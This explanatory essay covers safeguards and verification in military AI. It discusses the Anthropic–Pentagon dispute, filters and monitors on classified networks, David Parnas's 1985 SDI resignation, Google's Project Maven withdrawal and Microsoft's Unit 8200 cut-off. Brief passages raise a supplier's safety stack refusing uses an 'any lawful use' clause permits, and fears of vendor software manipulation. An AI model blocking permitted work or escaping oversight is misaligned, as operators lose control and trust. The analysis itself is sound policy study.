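# Verifying safeguards in military AI, and who is responsible when developers refuse

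## Safeguards, verification and the parties to a military AI contract

Armed forces buy artificial intelligence (AI) from private companies, some of which will sell it only with limits on its use. These limits matter because the same system can do very different jobs. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, can summarise intelligence reports and rank bombing targets, and the company that trained it may be willing to support only the first use. Such a company has to ask whether its limits will hold once the system runs inside a military network that the company's staff cannot see into, and who is responsible if the limits fail and the system helps to kill the wrong people.

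These questions became current in 2026 through a dispute between Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025). Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk. This designation is a finding that a supplier's products endanger national security systems, and it bars the products from those systems. Liang's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic described the move as punishment, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled largely in Anthropic's favour in its *Order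 on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under another statute, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists that case as still open in November.

### Three uses of military AI

The first use is office work and intelligence analysis. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports on a trial in which AI will help the Pentagon classify and handle its own secrets. *Pentaqon süni intellekti zirehli texnikaya və dəniz dronlarına inteqrasiya etməyi planlaşdırır* (Report, 2026), an Azerbaijani news agency's summary of a review by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office, reports that intelligence agencies already use AI to find military objects in satellite images and video. People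 usually have time to notice mistakes in this work, but it can still cause harm, because mass surveillance is a form of analysis and doesn't require a weapon.

In target recommendation, software proposes what to strike and a person decides. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which includes Claude, runs on classified networks. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman 2026) cites Washington Post reporting that Claude was generating proposed targets for the US campaign in Iran. The military is developing more such tools. According to Report, automatic target recognition was its main priority across the ten projects in the accountability office's review. The US Army also plans to fit its future XM30 infantry fighting vehicle with sensors that detect and track enemy drones so that soldiers can respond faster.

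An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. One example is a munition that circles over an area, detects an enemy radar signal and dives at the source without anyone approving the dive. Pentagon policy permits such weapons but requires testing before deployment and "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. In December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on deadlines for the command, which Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

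These uses are hard to separate. A program that labels vehicles in satellite images does analysis until someone feeds its labels into a target list. Target recommendation comes close to autonomy when the person approving has no time to think. Human control means a person can actually understand, approve and stop an attack, which takes more than a button. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that an operator with less than five seconds to decide may only be rubber-stamping, and it wants Congress to write a "five-second rule" into law, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*. A supplier that bans one use and permits a closely related one therefore has to know how the customer has connected the software and how people work with it, and it cannot learn either from the model.

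### Where a safeguard can sit

A safeguard is any measure meant to keep an AI system within set limits. Safeguards can include model training, filters, monitors, contract terms, human approval steps and laws. The Anthropic litigation provides the fullest public account of who controls each of these on a classified network, which carries secret information and admits only cleared users. That account concerns Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers, and much of it rests on Anthropic's own evidence, which the Pentagon did not rebut.

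A supplier has the most influence over a model during training, when it can adjust which requests the model tends to refuse or answer, but loses that influence at delivery. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that a deployed Claude model is static and that Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. To make changes, Anthropic must train a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before operational use. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) likewise states that the company can influence how its models operate for the Pentagon "only prior to operational deployment". Even before deployment, training does not guarantee good behaviour, because language models sometimes act in ways their developers did not intend.

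A filter is separate software that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks some of them. Control of the filter depends on who runs the system around the model. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can intervene while someone is using it, but Claude Gov's only runtime safeguard cannot. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI commits to supplying its models for classified work only through a cloud and to keeping control of its safety stack, meaning the filters, monitors and refusal training that a supplier runs around its model. It says it will keep running and updating its classifiers, the programs that flag forbidden requests. This is OpenAI's own description, and the full contract is not public. Google reportedly accepted less control. Axios, citing a report by The Information, says Google agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government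 asks.

A monitor records what happens without intervening, so its value depends on who reads the record. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can see neither the scores nor the prompts. OpenAI, by contrast, says its cloud arrangement will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits. The Pentagon is also still considering how much a supplier may see on a classified network. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* describes a study, ordered in October 2026, whose subjects include how vendors get access to customer data on those networks.

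Limits on a model's use are easiest to write into the contract, but hard to enforce there. A usage policy is a set of contract terms that prohibit certain uses of a model. The district court called Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon "a purely contractual limit", which the company could not enforce by technical means. If the customer breaks the terms, the supplier can complain, sue or end the contract, but Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law, points out that it can do so only after the breach. Under ordinary federal procurement rules, a contractor in a dispute usually has to keep performing the contract and seek money later, and a decision may take months or years. The Pentagon has also moved to take limits out of contracts altogether by insisting on an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, regardless of the supplier's policy.

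The armed force alone controls human approval of attacks, including who gives it, what that person sees on the screen and how long they have. A supplier can design a product that prompts an officer for approval, but it cannot make the officer read what is on the screen. OpenAI says its own security-cleared engineers and safety researchers will assist the government, but it does not claim that they approve strikes.

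Law binds the government whether or not a contract mentions it, and a supplier cannot bargain it away. But the government interprets the law first, and in secret operations often nobody else does until long afterwards. New law would help only where it is specific. Axios judged that Congress was "far from passing" limits on military AI when Google made its deal. OpenAI reportedly made the firmest technical promises, however, and Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that it also supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses.

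Once a model is on the customer's network, the customer tends to control the safeguards that could stop a forbidden use as it happens, which weakens the supplier's position. The Pentagon has the opposite worry, that a supplier that can still reach its product after delivery might interrupt an operation it dislikes. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* quotes a government lawyer, Eric Hamilton, on the fear that Anthropic would "manipulate the software" so that it no longer worked as the military expected. The California court found that Anthropic had no such access. A supplier without access is hard to accuse of sabotage, but it can also enforce very little. The Pentagon's broader concern remains, because a filter strong enough to block an unlawful strike can also block a lawful one, by mistake or by design, while soldiers are depending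 on it. Tillipman asks what happens if a safety stack refuses something that an "any lawful use" clause allows, and the published terms do not answer this question.

### What verification means

Verification means producing evidence that a safeguard exists and works. Someone other than the party making the claim must be able to check that evidence. Any proposal for verification must specify what is being claimed, who checks it, and what evidence they may see.

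Claims about a model need different evidence from claims about its use. A tester can check the claim that a model refuses to choose targets by trying a few thousand prompts before deployment, but only records of actual use can support the claim that nobody has used it to choose targets. Claiming that a safeguard exists is also weaker than claiming that it works. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of an inspector who may need to find out whether a model is open to misuse because someone trained its safeguards away or because they were never good enough. These faults look alike from outside, but different parties are responsible for them.

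When one party verifies a safeguard, everyone else has to trust that party's report. The Pentagon tests Claude models by giving them prompts that mimic real tasks and comparing the answers with baselines and with human responses. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these tests, so they independently check what it says about its product. But if the Pentagon also verifies a promise about how it will use that product, it is checking itself. If OpenAI's classifiers do the checking instead, OpenAI gets evidence that does not come from its customer. The public still depends on OpenAI to report what it finds, however, and secrecy rules may stop it from reporting much.

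The evidence could include test results, the model itself, records of prompts, or logs of who approved what and when. Secrecy limits both who can check the evidence and what they can see. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of two rival states that want to prove to each other that their drones require a human in the loop. Neither state trusts the other to inspect its own drones, and neither will give its software and mission logs to the rival's engineers, who could learn from them what the drone can detect and how to fool it. A neutral inspector would need access that only the inspected state can grant. If each side demonstrated a single drone on a test range, that would only show how that drone worked that day. A special chip could report how the drone is configured, but *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*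 (2025) acknowledges that the drone's owner might swap the chip out once a conflict begins.

### The parties and their responsibilities

Six parties recur in disputes over military AI, and they differ as much in what they know as in what they control. An individual engineer may know a system's faults better than anyone, but controls little beyond his or her own work and speech. For example, Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly objected that Google "can't veto usage" under its Pentagon agreement. The model developer, the company that trains the AI, knows the model well but knows very little about the battlefield, and its bargaining power falls as the number of alternatives grows. The Pentagon had cleared eight firms for its classified networks by May 2026, and Fudan University argues that having several models available lets the military weaken any one company's ability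 to enforce its own policy.

A prime contractor often stands between the developer and the military. This firm holds the main contract and builds the model into a product, as Palantir does with Maven. The developer's terms may then bind the contractor under one agreement while the government works under another, and a limit in the first can be missing from the second. The armed force chooses the use, runs the network and keeps most of the records. The legislature makes law, approves money and can demand evidence that a company has no right to see. Other states are not parties to the contract, but they have to decide whether to believe claims about the weapons they face.

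When something goes wrong, "responsibility" can mean four things. Legal liability is a duty under civil law, usually contract or negligence law, to pay for a loss or put it right. Criminal guilt is a court's finding that a person committed an offence, such as a war crime, and normally requires proof of what that person knew or intended. State responsibility is a country's duty under international law to answer and make amends for breaches by its organs, including its armed forces. Moral responsibility means deserving blame, given what one knew and could have done, whatever a court decides.

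Legal liability and moral blame for a single death can fall on different parties. If targeting software labels a family's lorry as a rocket launcher and an officer with four seconds to decide approves the strike, the state may owe reparation even though the officer, who believed the label, committed no crime. The victims may have no practical way to sue the developer. An engineer who knew that the software confused lorries with launchers and said nothing may deserve a good deal of blame but never face a court.

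## David Parnas and missile defence software, 1985

In June 1985 David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, resigned from a panel advising the Pentagon on software for a defence against nuclear missiles. He had concluded that nobody could ever have good grounds to trust the software. He did not object to weapons work in general. He had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft, and Mohr's *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985) reported that he remained a consultant to the US Navy.

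The defence was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which the press called "Star Wars". In March 1983 President Reagan had asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", and the SDI office hoped to spend $33 billion on research over six years. Planners imagined using sensors and weapons in orbit and on the ground to attack each missile at several points in its flight. A missile's engines burn for a few minutes, and it then releases about ten warheads, perhaps with decoys. These coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. Once they re-enter the atmosphere, the defenders may have 40 seconds left to intercept them.

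Battle-management software would have to connect all this. It would detect launches, calculate paths, tell warheads from decoys, assign a weapon to each target and check whether the shot had worked. An early official study estimated that this would take 10 million lines of code. According to Adams's US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, some analysts put the figure above 40 million by 1990.

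The SDI office offered nine scientists $1,000 a day each to study the computing problem. Parnas went to the first meeting, thought about the problem for some weeks and resigned. He sent eight short essays with his resignation letter and published them as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

### Why Parnas thought nobody could trust the software

His most general reason applies to all software. Engineers can trust a bridge without testing every possible load, because small changes in load cause small changes in how the bridge behaves. If a beam bends one centimetre under ten tonnes and two under twenty, an engineer can be fairly sure how far it will bend under fifteen. Mathematicians call such behaviour continuous. Software lacks this property. A tracking program with room in memory for 1,024 objects might handle 1,024 perfectly and crash at 1,025.

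The alternative is to test every case. That worked for older digital devices, which had few possible states, and it still works for much computer hardware, because a chip repeats small circuits that engineers can test completely. A large program has an enormous number of states and little repetition. If its behaviour depends on just 100 independent yes-or-no conditions, they can combine in 2^100 ways, or about 1.3 × 10^30. Testing every combination at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. Parnas wrote that dividing the program into small modules helps, but that people still cannot foresee all the ways the modules will interact.

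Armed forces nonetheless use a great deal of software, and much of it works. Parnas explained this by describing programming as a trial-and-error craft. Programmers expect their first version to be wrong, so they test it in realistic conditions and keep repairing it while people use it. He objected that SDI would allow neither realistic testing nor repair during use.

Nobody could test the system realistically, because that would take a full nuclear attack. Even a minor change to the software in a military aircraft goes through extensive ground tests and then flights that come close to battle conditions, and faults still turn up in combat.

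A missile attack might be over in half an hour, which would leave no time to find and correct a software fault, and very little for a person to step in. Other military software had been debugged in the field. The Navy sent programmers to its ships by helicopter, and trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam still had debugging notes on their walls.

Programmers also have to make assumptions about how an enemy target looks and moves before they can decide how the software will recognise it, how often the sensors should take readings and how to filter out noise. The Soviet Union could change some of these characteristics on the day of the attack. Parnas doubted that even a human expert could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight, which would leave programmers with no known method to copy.

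The attacker would also destroy parts of the defence, and the software would have to keep working with whatever remained. Parnas had seen programs handle equipment failures only when four conditions held: past experience showed which failures to expect, the failures were rare and independent of one another, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. SDI met none of these conditions. The designers couldn't work out the heaviest load the computers would face, because it depended on how many objects the enemy launched.

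Parnas also considered the usual remedies, including mathematical proof and artificial intelligence. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, the exact statement of what it should do. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, but the bigger problem was that nobody could write a reliable specification for a battle against unknown weapons, and a program can meet a wrong specification perfectly. Artificial intelligence in 1985 often meant collecting rules of thumb from human experts and adding another rule whenever the program failed. Parnas trusted such programs even less than ordinary ones, because nobody could tell when they would fail. Modern models learn from data instead, so this criticism doesn't apply to them directly, but it is still difficult to specify what software should do against an unknown enemy.

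Commander James Offutt, an official in the SDI office, partly agreed. He told Mohr it was "probably true" that current programming techniques would not be reliable, but said SDI was a research programme and that computer simulation could provide realistic tests. Simulation can find many faults, but its builders have to guess what the enemy will do. If the programmers made the same wrong guess, the test will not expose it.

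### The Eastport reply

The rest of the panel continued under its chairman, Danny Cohen, and reported in December. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) accepted much of what Parnas had said. It described fairly rigid limits on how complex and reliable software could be. It also criticised the contractors for designing the weapons and sensors first and leaving the software until later, at under five per cent of the total cost. Yet it concluded that the software could be built with technology that could be developed "within the next several years", provided that the designers shaped the whole system around it.

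The panel proposed a loosely coordinated system in which satellites would form battle groups and fight largely on local information. Only command authority and an overall view of the situation would be centralised. In a fully centralised design, by contrast, every sensor feeds one shared picture of the battle and the software assigns all the weapons from it. Loosely coordinated groups would sometimes shoot at the same missile, but the panel calculated that tight coordination to avoid this waste would improve performance by only about 20 per cent. It thought this a small gain for a design that was so much harder to test.

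The panel argued that if coordination was loose, engineers could test parts of the system and infer how the whole would perform. It pointed out that the United States already trusted its own nuclear missiles on this basis. The panel conceded that a missile defence, like the missile force, could not be tested at full scale short of war. But if a missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about 80 per cent of such missiles to hit their targets in an attack, because one missile's failure doesn't generally cause another's.

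This argument depends heavily on failures being independent. If 100 interceptors each work 80 per cent of the time and fail independently, about 80 will work and a total failure is practically impossible. But if they all run the same program, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the attack includes something the program cannot handle, they will all fail together one time in five. Each interceptor still has an 80 per cent chance of working, so tests of single interceptors could give the same result in both cases.

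Parnas had already listed independent failures among the conditions that SDI could not meet. In December he told a Senate subcommittee that his criticisms applied to decentralised designs too, as Gordon reported in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (1985). Solomon Buchsbaum, a vice president at Bell Laboratories, replied that the American telephone network was more reliable than its individual parts. Parnas answered that the network had had years of heavy use and no enemy trying to make it fail. His answer is strong because battle groups that share software and face the same new decoy can all make the same mistake, however little they communicate.

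The panel's members didn't accept this. In *Star Wars Software* (1986), part of an exchange of letters in *Science*, Cohen and Seitz complained that Parnas and another critic, Herbert Lin, were responding to their own concerns and not to the report. In *"Star Wars" Revisited*, a guide to teaching the controversy, Bowyer (2002) compares the arguments Parnas and Charles Seitz made at a debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and judges that Parnas was essentially right. Seitz explained how engineers might build a useful system, but didn't really explain how they could test that it met its requirements.

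The two sides also wanted different things from the system. Adams traces part of the dispute to Reagan's speech, which Parnas took as a promise to end the nuclear threat, while Cohen counted any progress towards missile defence as an achievement. The panel expected early versions only to make Soviet planners less certain that an attack would succeed. A defence of unknown reliability might do that, but Parnas (1986) argued in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* that an untrustworthy defence would leave the country dependent on the threat of retaliation.

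### The programme after he left

Parnas's resignation did not stop SDI. Nearly five years after Reagan's speech, *Future SDI (Strategic Defense Initiative) decision making* found that Congress was still expanding the programme's funding, though some said its main goal had moved from protecting the population to strengthening deterrence. By 1990 the plan had three phases, and the first aimed only to reduce Soviet planners' confidence.

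Testing also received more attention. The SDI office organised a National Test Bed for simulations in 1988, and *SDS Software Testing and Evaluation* (Youngblut, Brykczynski and colleagues, 1989) reviewed the available testing methods and recommended further research. Parnas can't take sole credit for these changes, since the Eastport panel had also pressed for simulation and more modest early goals. The space-based shield had still not been deployed when the Clinton administration ended the programme under its old name in 1993.

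Some later officials were willing to deploy missile defences without the confidence that Parnas had demanded. In 2001 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said that the United States would probably deploy some defences before it had finished testing them. According to Bowyer, he argued that even a system that did not work properly would make an adversary hesitate.

### What an engineer can do today

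An engineer with similar doubts can object inside the organisation, disclose the problem to an outside authority, refuse the task or resign. Parnas objected and resigned at the same time, then took his reasons to the public and to Congress. He was well placed to do so because he had a university post. He expected to lose all his military contracts, but told an interviewer in *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987) that this had not happened. The panel also discussed only unclassified information, whereas an engineer who finds a fault on a classified network may commit a crime by publishing the details.

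Parnas thought engineers had a duty to speak out, and his resignation letter said they should tell the president that they had "no technological magic" to offer. Some colleagues privately agreed that the software was impossible but wanted the programme to continue because it would pay for good research. Parnas questioned whether that was honest and saw no justification for keeping up the pretence. He later made the charge more directly in *SDI* (Parnas, 1988), an essay subtitled "A Violation of Professional Responsibility".

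Professional codes support much of this. Under the 2018 code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main society for computer scientists, members should evaluate systems thoroughly and report signs of risk that might lead to harm. If their leaders do nothing, members may need to blow the whistle, although, according to the code, careless reporting can also do harm. Under the code of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), members should put public safety first and promptly disclose dangers to the public. A separate software engineering code, which the ACM and the IEEE's Computer Society adopted jointly, comes closest to Parnas's argument because under it engineers should approve software only if they have a well-founded belief that it is safe, meets its specifications and has passed appropriate tests.

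None of these codes forbids weapons work, and none can protect a member's job. Their force is also limited because many programmers belong to neither society and need no licence to work. Parnas (1994) observed in *Professional responsibilities of software engineers* that people often enter the field without an engineering education or professional registration.

Legal protection for defence contractors' staff comes mainly from a federal statute, 10 U.S.C. 4701. As it stood in 2025, it barred contractors and subcontractors from dismissing, demoting or otherwise punishing employees for certain disclosures. The employee must reasonably believe that the information is evidence of one of the following:

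- gross mismanagement of a Pentagon contract or gross waste of Pentagon money
- an abuse of authority or a breach of law connected with a contract
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety

Whether the statute covers a disclosure depends on who receives it as well as what it contains. The statute covers disclosures to members of Congress, inspectors general, Congress's auditors, the Pentagon officials who oversee the contract, law enforcement and the courts. It also covers reports to people in the company whose job is to deal with misconduct, but not disclosures to journalists. An employee who suffers reprisals complains first to the Pentagon's inspector general and can later go to court if the Pentagon provides no remedy.

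These rules leave large gaps for someone in Parnas's position. A letter to the official in charge of the contract might be protected, but publishing the essays would not be. The statute gives no right to reveal classified information, and it excludes much contract work for the intelligence agencies. It protects disclosure but does not mention refusing an assignment. It is unclear whether "we cannot show that this works" amounts to evidence of gross waste or a specific danger, particularly when the Pentagon knows about the uncertainty and has accepted it.

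Lawmakers have begun to write whistleblower protections specifically for AI workers. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect workers who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law or failures to address serious dangers from AI. California enacted a narrower law, SB 53, that September. It protects certain safety staff at the largest developers when they report catastrophic risks, but its definition of such a risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. It may therefore give little help to an engineer worried about a lawful military use.

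### Refusing what nobody can verify

Refusing to build a weapon because it can't be verified calls for a different answer than refusing because one disapproves of it. Realistic tests, and a chance to repair the faults they exposed, would have met much of Parnas's objection in 1985, but they wouldn't persuade someone who believes that missile defence makes nuclear war more likely. The objection that a weapon can't be trusted should also matter to a general who wants it, because the general will depend on it.

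People do mix technical objections with political ones. A draft *Statement on SDI* from 1985, in the files of the AI researcher John McCarthy, accused critics of using computer science to support positions they held for other reasons. Parnas's own objections had widened by 1987, when he called SDI dangerous because it would provoke the building of more nuclear weapons. He also wanted no further contracts with the US military, which he no longer considered a force for security. He still would not rule out all weapons work, because he thought refusal might sometimes leave the world to "its worst enemies". His objection was by then partly to the military itself, but that doesn't weaken his earlier argument about testing. The Eastport panel had accepted that argument's central premise, that no full-scale test was possible.

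Even so, engineering alone can't settle how much confidence is enough. A program that sorts office documents can be useful with many faults, but a shield meant to replace nuclear deterrence needs to work the first time. Engineers have special authority on what the tests show, but much less on how much risk a country should run. An engineer who refuses to work on a system because it can't be verified should be able to name the evidence that would be sufficient, even if nobody can obtain it. For Parnas, that evidence was seeing the software work in repeated, realistic use.

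## Two suppliers that withdrew, and who took over their work

When Parnas resigned, the Pentagon lost one adviser and the panel continued without him. A company that withdraws takes its product with it, so the armed force has to find another supplier or do without. Google gave up a Pentagon contract in 2018 after its employees protested, and Microsoft cut off part of its service to an Israeli intelligence unit in 2025 after journalists reported what the unit was storing. Both customers seem to have found ways to continue, as people who think such refusals are pointless would have predicted.

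### Google and Project Maven, 2018

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody looked at the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Maven's software searched the video for objects such as vehicles and people and marked them for an analyst to check. Google joined in September 2017 under an 18-month contract that let the Pentagon use Google's AI tools on drone footage.

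The early software was poor. Lawfare, a US website on law and national security, recounts in its review of Katrina Manson's book about the project that one group of special operators found the software useless and disconnected it. It later showed some promise during a raid, when an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom human screeners had missed, but more than half its detections were still wrong.

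Google called its part in the project "nonoffensive". SiliconANGLE (2018) explained that the company meant nobody would use its software to fly drones or launch weapons. But an analyst who knows where the vehicles are can pass one on as a target. The New York Times reported that the technology could improve the targeting of drone strikes, and that more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter of protest to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

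The signatories, who eventually numbered about 4,000, wanted Google to cancel its work on Maven and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". The Software Ethics Casebook quotes their statement that Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility" for its technologies to third parties. The Intercept (2018) reported that more than 700 academics signed a separate letter. They asked Google and its parent company, Alphabet, to promise not to develop military technologies and not to use the personal data they collected for military purposes. About a dozen employees resigned.

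On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that there would be "no follow-on to Maven" when the contract ended in March 2019, according to Fortune (2018). Google was declining to renew the contract, a milder step than breaking it, so the Pentagon had about nine months to find another supplier.

Google then published a set of AI principles. In them Google listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

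- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

This was much narrower than the ban the employees had asked for. Google said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It isn't even clear that the principles would have excluded Maven. A defender could say that labelling lorries in a video is mainly meant to inform an analyst, while a critic could answer that the labels directly facilitate injury once the analyst starts choosing targets. Google alone would decide who was right, because the principles were a public promise and gave no outsider power to check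 or enforce them.

The principles also listed factors that Google would weigh when deciding whether to supply a technology, including whether the technology was unique or "more generally available". Google could therefore argue in a future case that a customer could easily get the same thing elsewhere.

### Who took over Maven, and what it became

Several companies did parts of the work after Google withdrew. Data Center Dynamics reported that Microsoft began in 2019 on a contract worth about $30 million, and Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, began in 2020 on one worth about $20 million. Both helped the military identify objects in drone and other aerial footage. The public learned of this only because Jack Poulson of Tech Inquiry, a group that studies government technology contracts, found the records.

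Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the best-known successor. The Next Web's *Palantir took over Project Maven* (2019) reported its involvement that December, and CSIS describes it as the project's main industry partner ever since. However, Poulson questions the common claim that Palantir and the weapons company Anduril "took over" from Google. In *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, he points out that public records do not show what work Microsoft and Amazon continued to do. He also notes that another contractor, Rebellion Defense, reportedly failed at its share of the work. The Pentagon found substitutes, but it tried several, and some were worse than others.

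Google's departure hurt the Pentagon at the time. The Center for Public Integrity, drawing on internal Pentagon documents and interviews with senior officials, reported that the department was reeling and had no clear plan for winning over Silicon Valley. Lawfare's review calls the episode a major setback. Yet use of Maven spread that same year to more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan.

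By 2026 the project did far more than label video. Its main product, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. According to CSIS, a user can select a target that the software has detected, compare the aircraft or weapons available to strike it, order the strike and watch the result, all in the same program. The labelling software still does much the same job as in 2018, putting a box around a vehicle, but Google's "nonoffensive" description would be hard to apply to a system in which the user can order an attack a few steps later.

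CSIS reports that the system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times as many as was possible before it existed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an army corps used it with about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The system reportedly had over 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates roughly 80,000 for 2026, but that estimate relies on Palantir's own claim that the number doubles every six months.

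The Pentagon has also made the system harder to give up. In a memo of 9 March 2026, deputy defence secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a "program of record", a formally approved programme with its own place in the budget. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every US combatant command already used it. For the 2027 financial year, the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for the system and a related battle-management platform.

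### Google drops its weapons pledge, 2025

Google's refusal lasted less than seven years. In February 2025 it replaced its principles with a version that no longer ruled out weapons or surveillance, as Fortune (2025) reported. In *Responsible AI*, the post that announced the change, Google justified it by saying that AI had turned from a niche research subject into a general-purpose technology, that governments and standards bodies had published their own frameworks, and that countries were competing for leadership in the field. Google argued that democracies should lead, and that companies that shared their values should help support national security.

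This is a serious argument for doing some military work. If hostile states are going to use AI in war, a leading company that stays out may leave democratic armed forces worse equipped. It is weaker as a reason to drop the surveillance pledge, since a company can support a democracy's armed forces and still refuse to build surveillance that violates accepted norms. Google did promise to stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", and to assess whether each project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks. But it is much harder for outsiders to judge whether a company has weighed benefits and risks honestly than to tell whether it has broken a flat ban on weapons.

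The employees who might have objected had also lost influence. About 1,000 people had signed a protest letter by early May 2026, after Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks, but the company stood by the deal. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, interviewed Laura Nolan (not the reporter), a former employee who had resigned over Maven. She said that layoffs had weakened staff, and that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018, which made it harder to organise. Management could also point to rivals that had accepted similar terms. Most of Google's competitors had barely entered the field in 2018, but by 2026 the employees were asking Google to leave the work to them.

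### Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025

Microsoft's case began in August 2025, when the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population*, wrote that the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, had met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and had won his support for a customised, separate area within Azure. The unit then built a system that recorded and kept millions of mobile phone calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank.

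The Guardian said the journalists relied on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli military intelligence. Microsoft replied that Nadella had not known what kind of data the unit planned to store. According to Arab News' *Israel’s Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud* (2025), a summary of the investigation, the unit reportedly used the calls to identify bombing targets in Gaza, and the military used the stored information to blackmail or detain people or to justify killing them afterwards.

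Microsoft (2025) responded on 15 August that its standard terms of service prohibited storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians. It hired the law firm Covington & Burling to review the allegations, with technical help from an independent consultancy. The company already had a usage policy as a safeguard, but if the reports were right, the policy had failed to prevent this storage for years, and the company had learned of the breach from a newspaper.

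Microsoft could not see the breach because of its privacy commitments to customers. Its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company does not access customers' content in this type of investigation and had not done so here. He acknowledged that some of the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not get because of these commitments. Hospitals and banks that store records on Azure depend on the same commitments, and they would have reason to worry if Microsoft opened one customer's files because of an accusation. Anthropic also could not check how its product was used on a classified network, but that was because the customer controls access to the network.

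The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own business records instead. They examined financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and found evidence that supported "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including information about the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Such records can show that a customer is storing an enormous amount of data in a particular place, but not whether the files hold phone calls or satellite images. They work as verification only when someone else can say what the files contain. Here the journalists' sources described the content, and Microsoft's records confirmed the storage location those sources had given.

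On 25 September Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including specific cloud storage and AI services. He said the decision did not affect Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel. The Israeli military also kept its access to other Microsoft services (*IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data*, The Times of Israel).

By then the unit had apparently moved the data out of the Netherlands, within days of the first report in August, according to a Guardian article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian's questions, so Amazon's role remains unconfirmed. Lawfare reports that unnamed Israeli military officials told several news outlets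 that the unit had expected the cut-off and backed up its data. These officials had an interest in making Microsoft's action look harmless, but their account fits what the Guardian's sources said.

Seven weeks passed between the first report and the cut-off. A supplier that suspends service as soon as a newspaper accuses a customer may punish an innocent one, and an armed force would be right to worry about depending on it. But investigating first gives a guilty customer time to move its work elsewhere.

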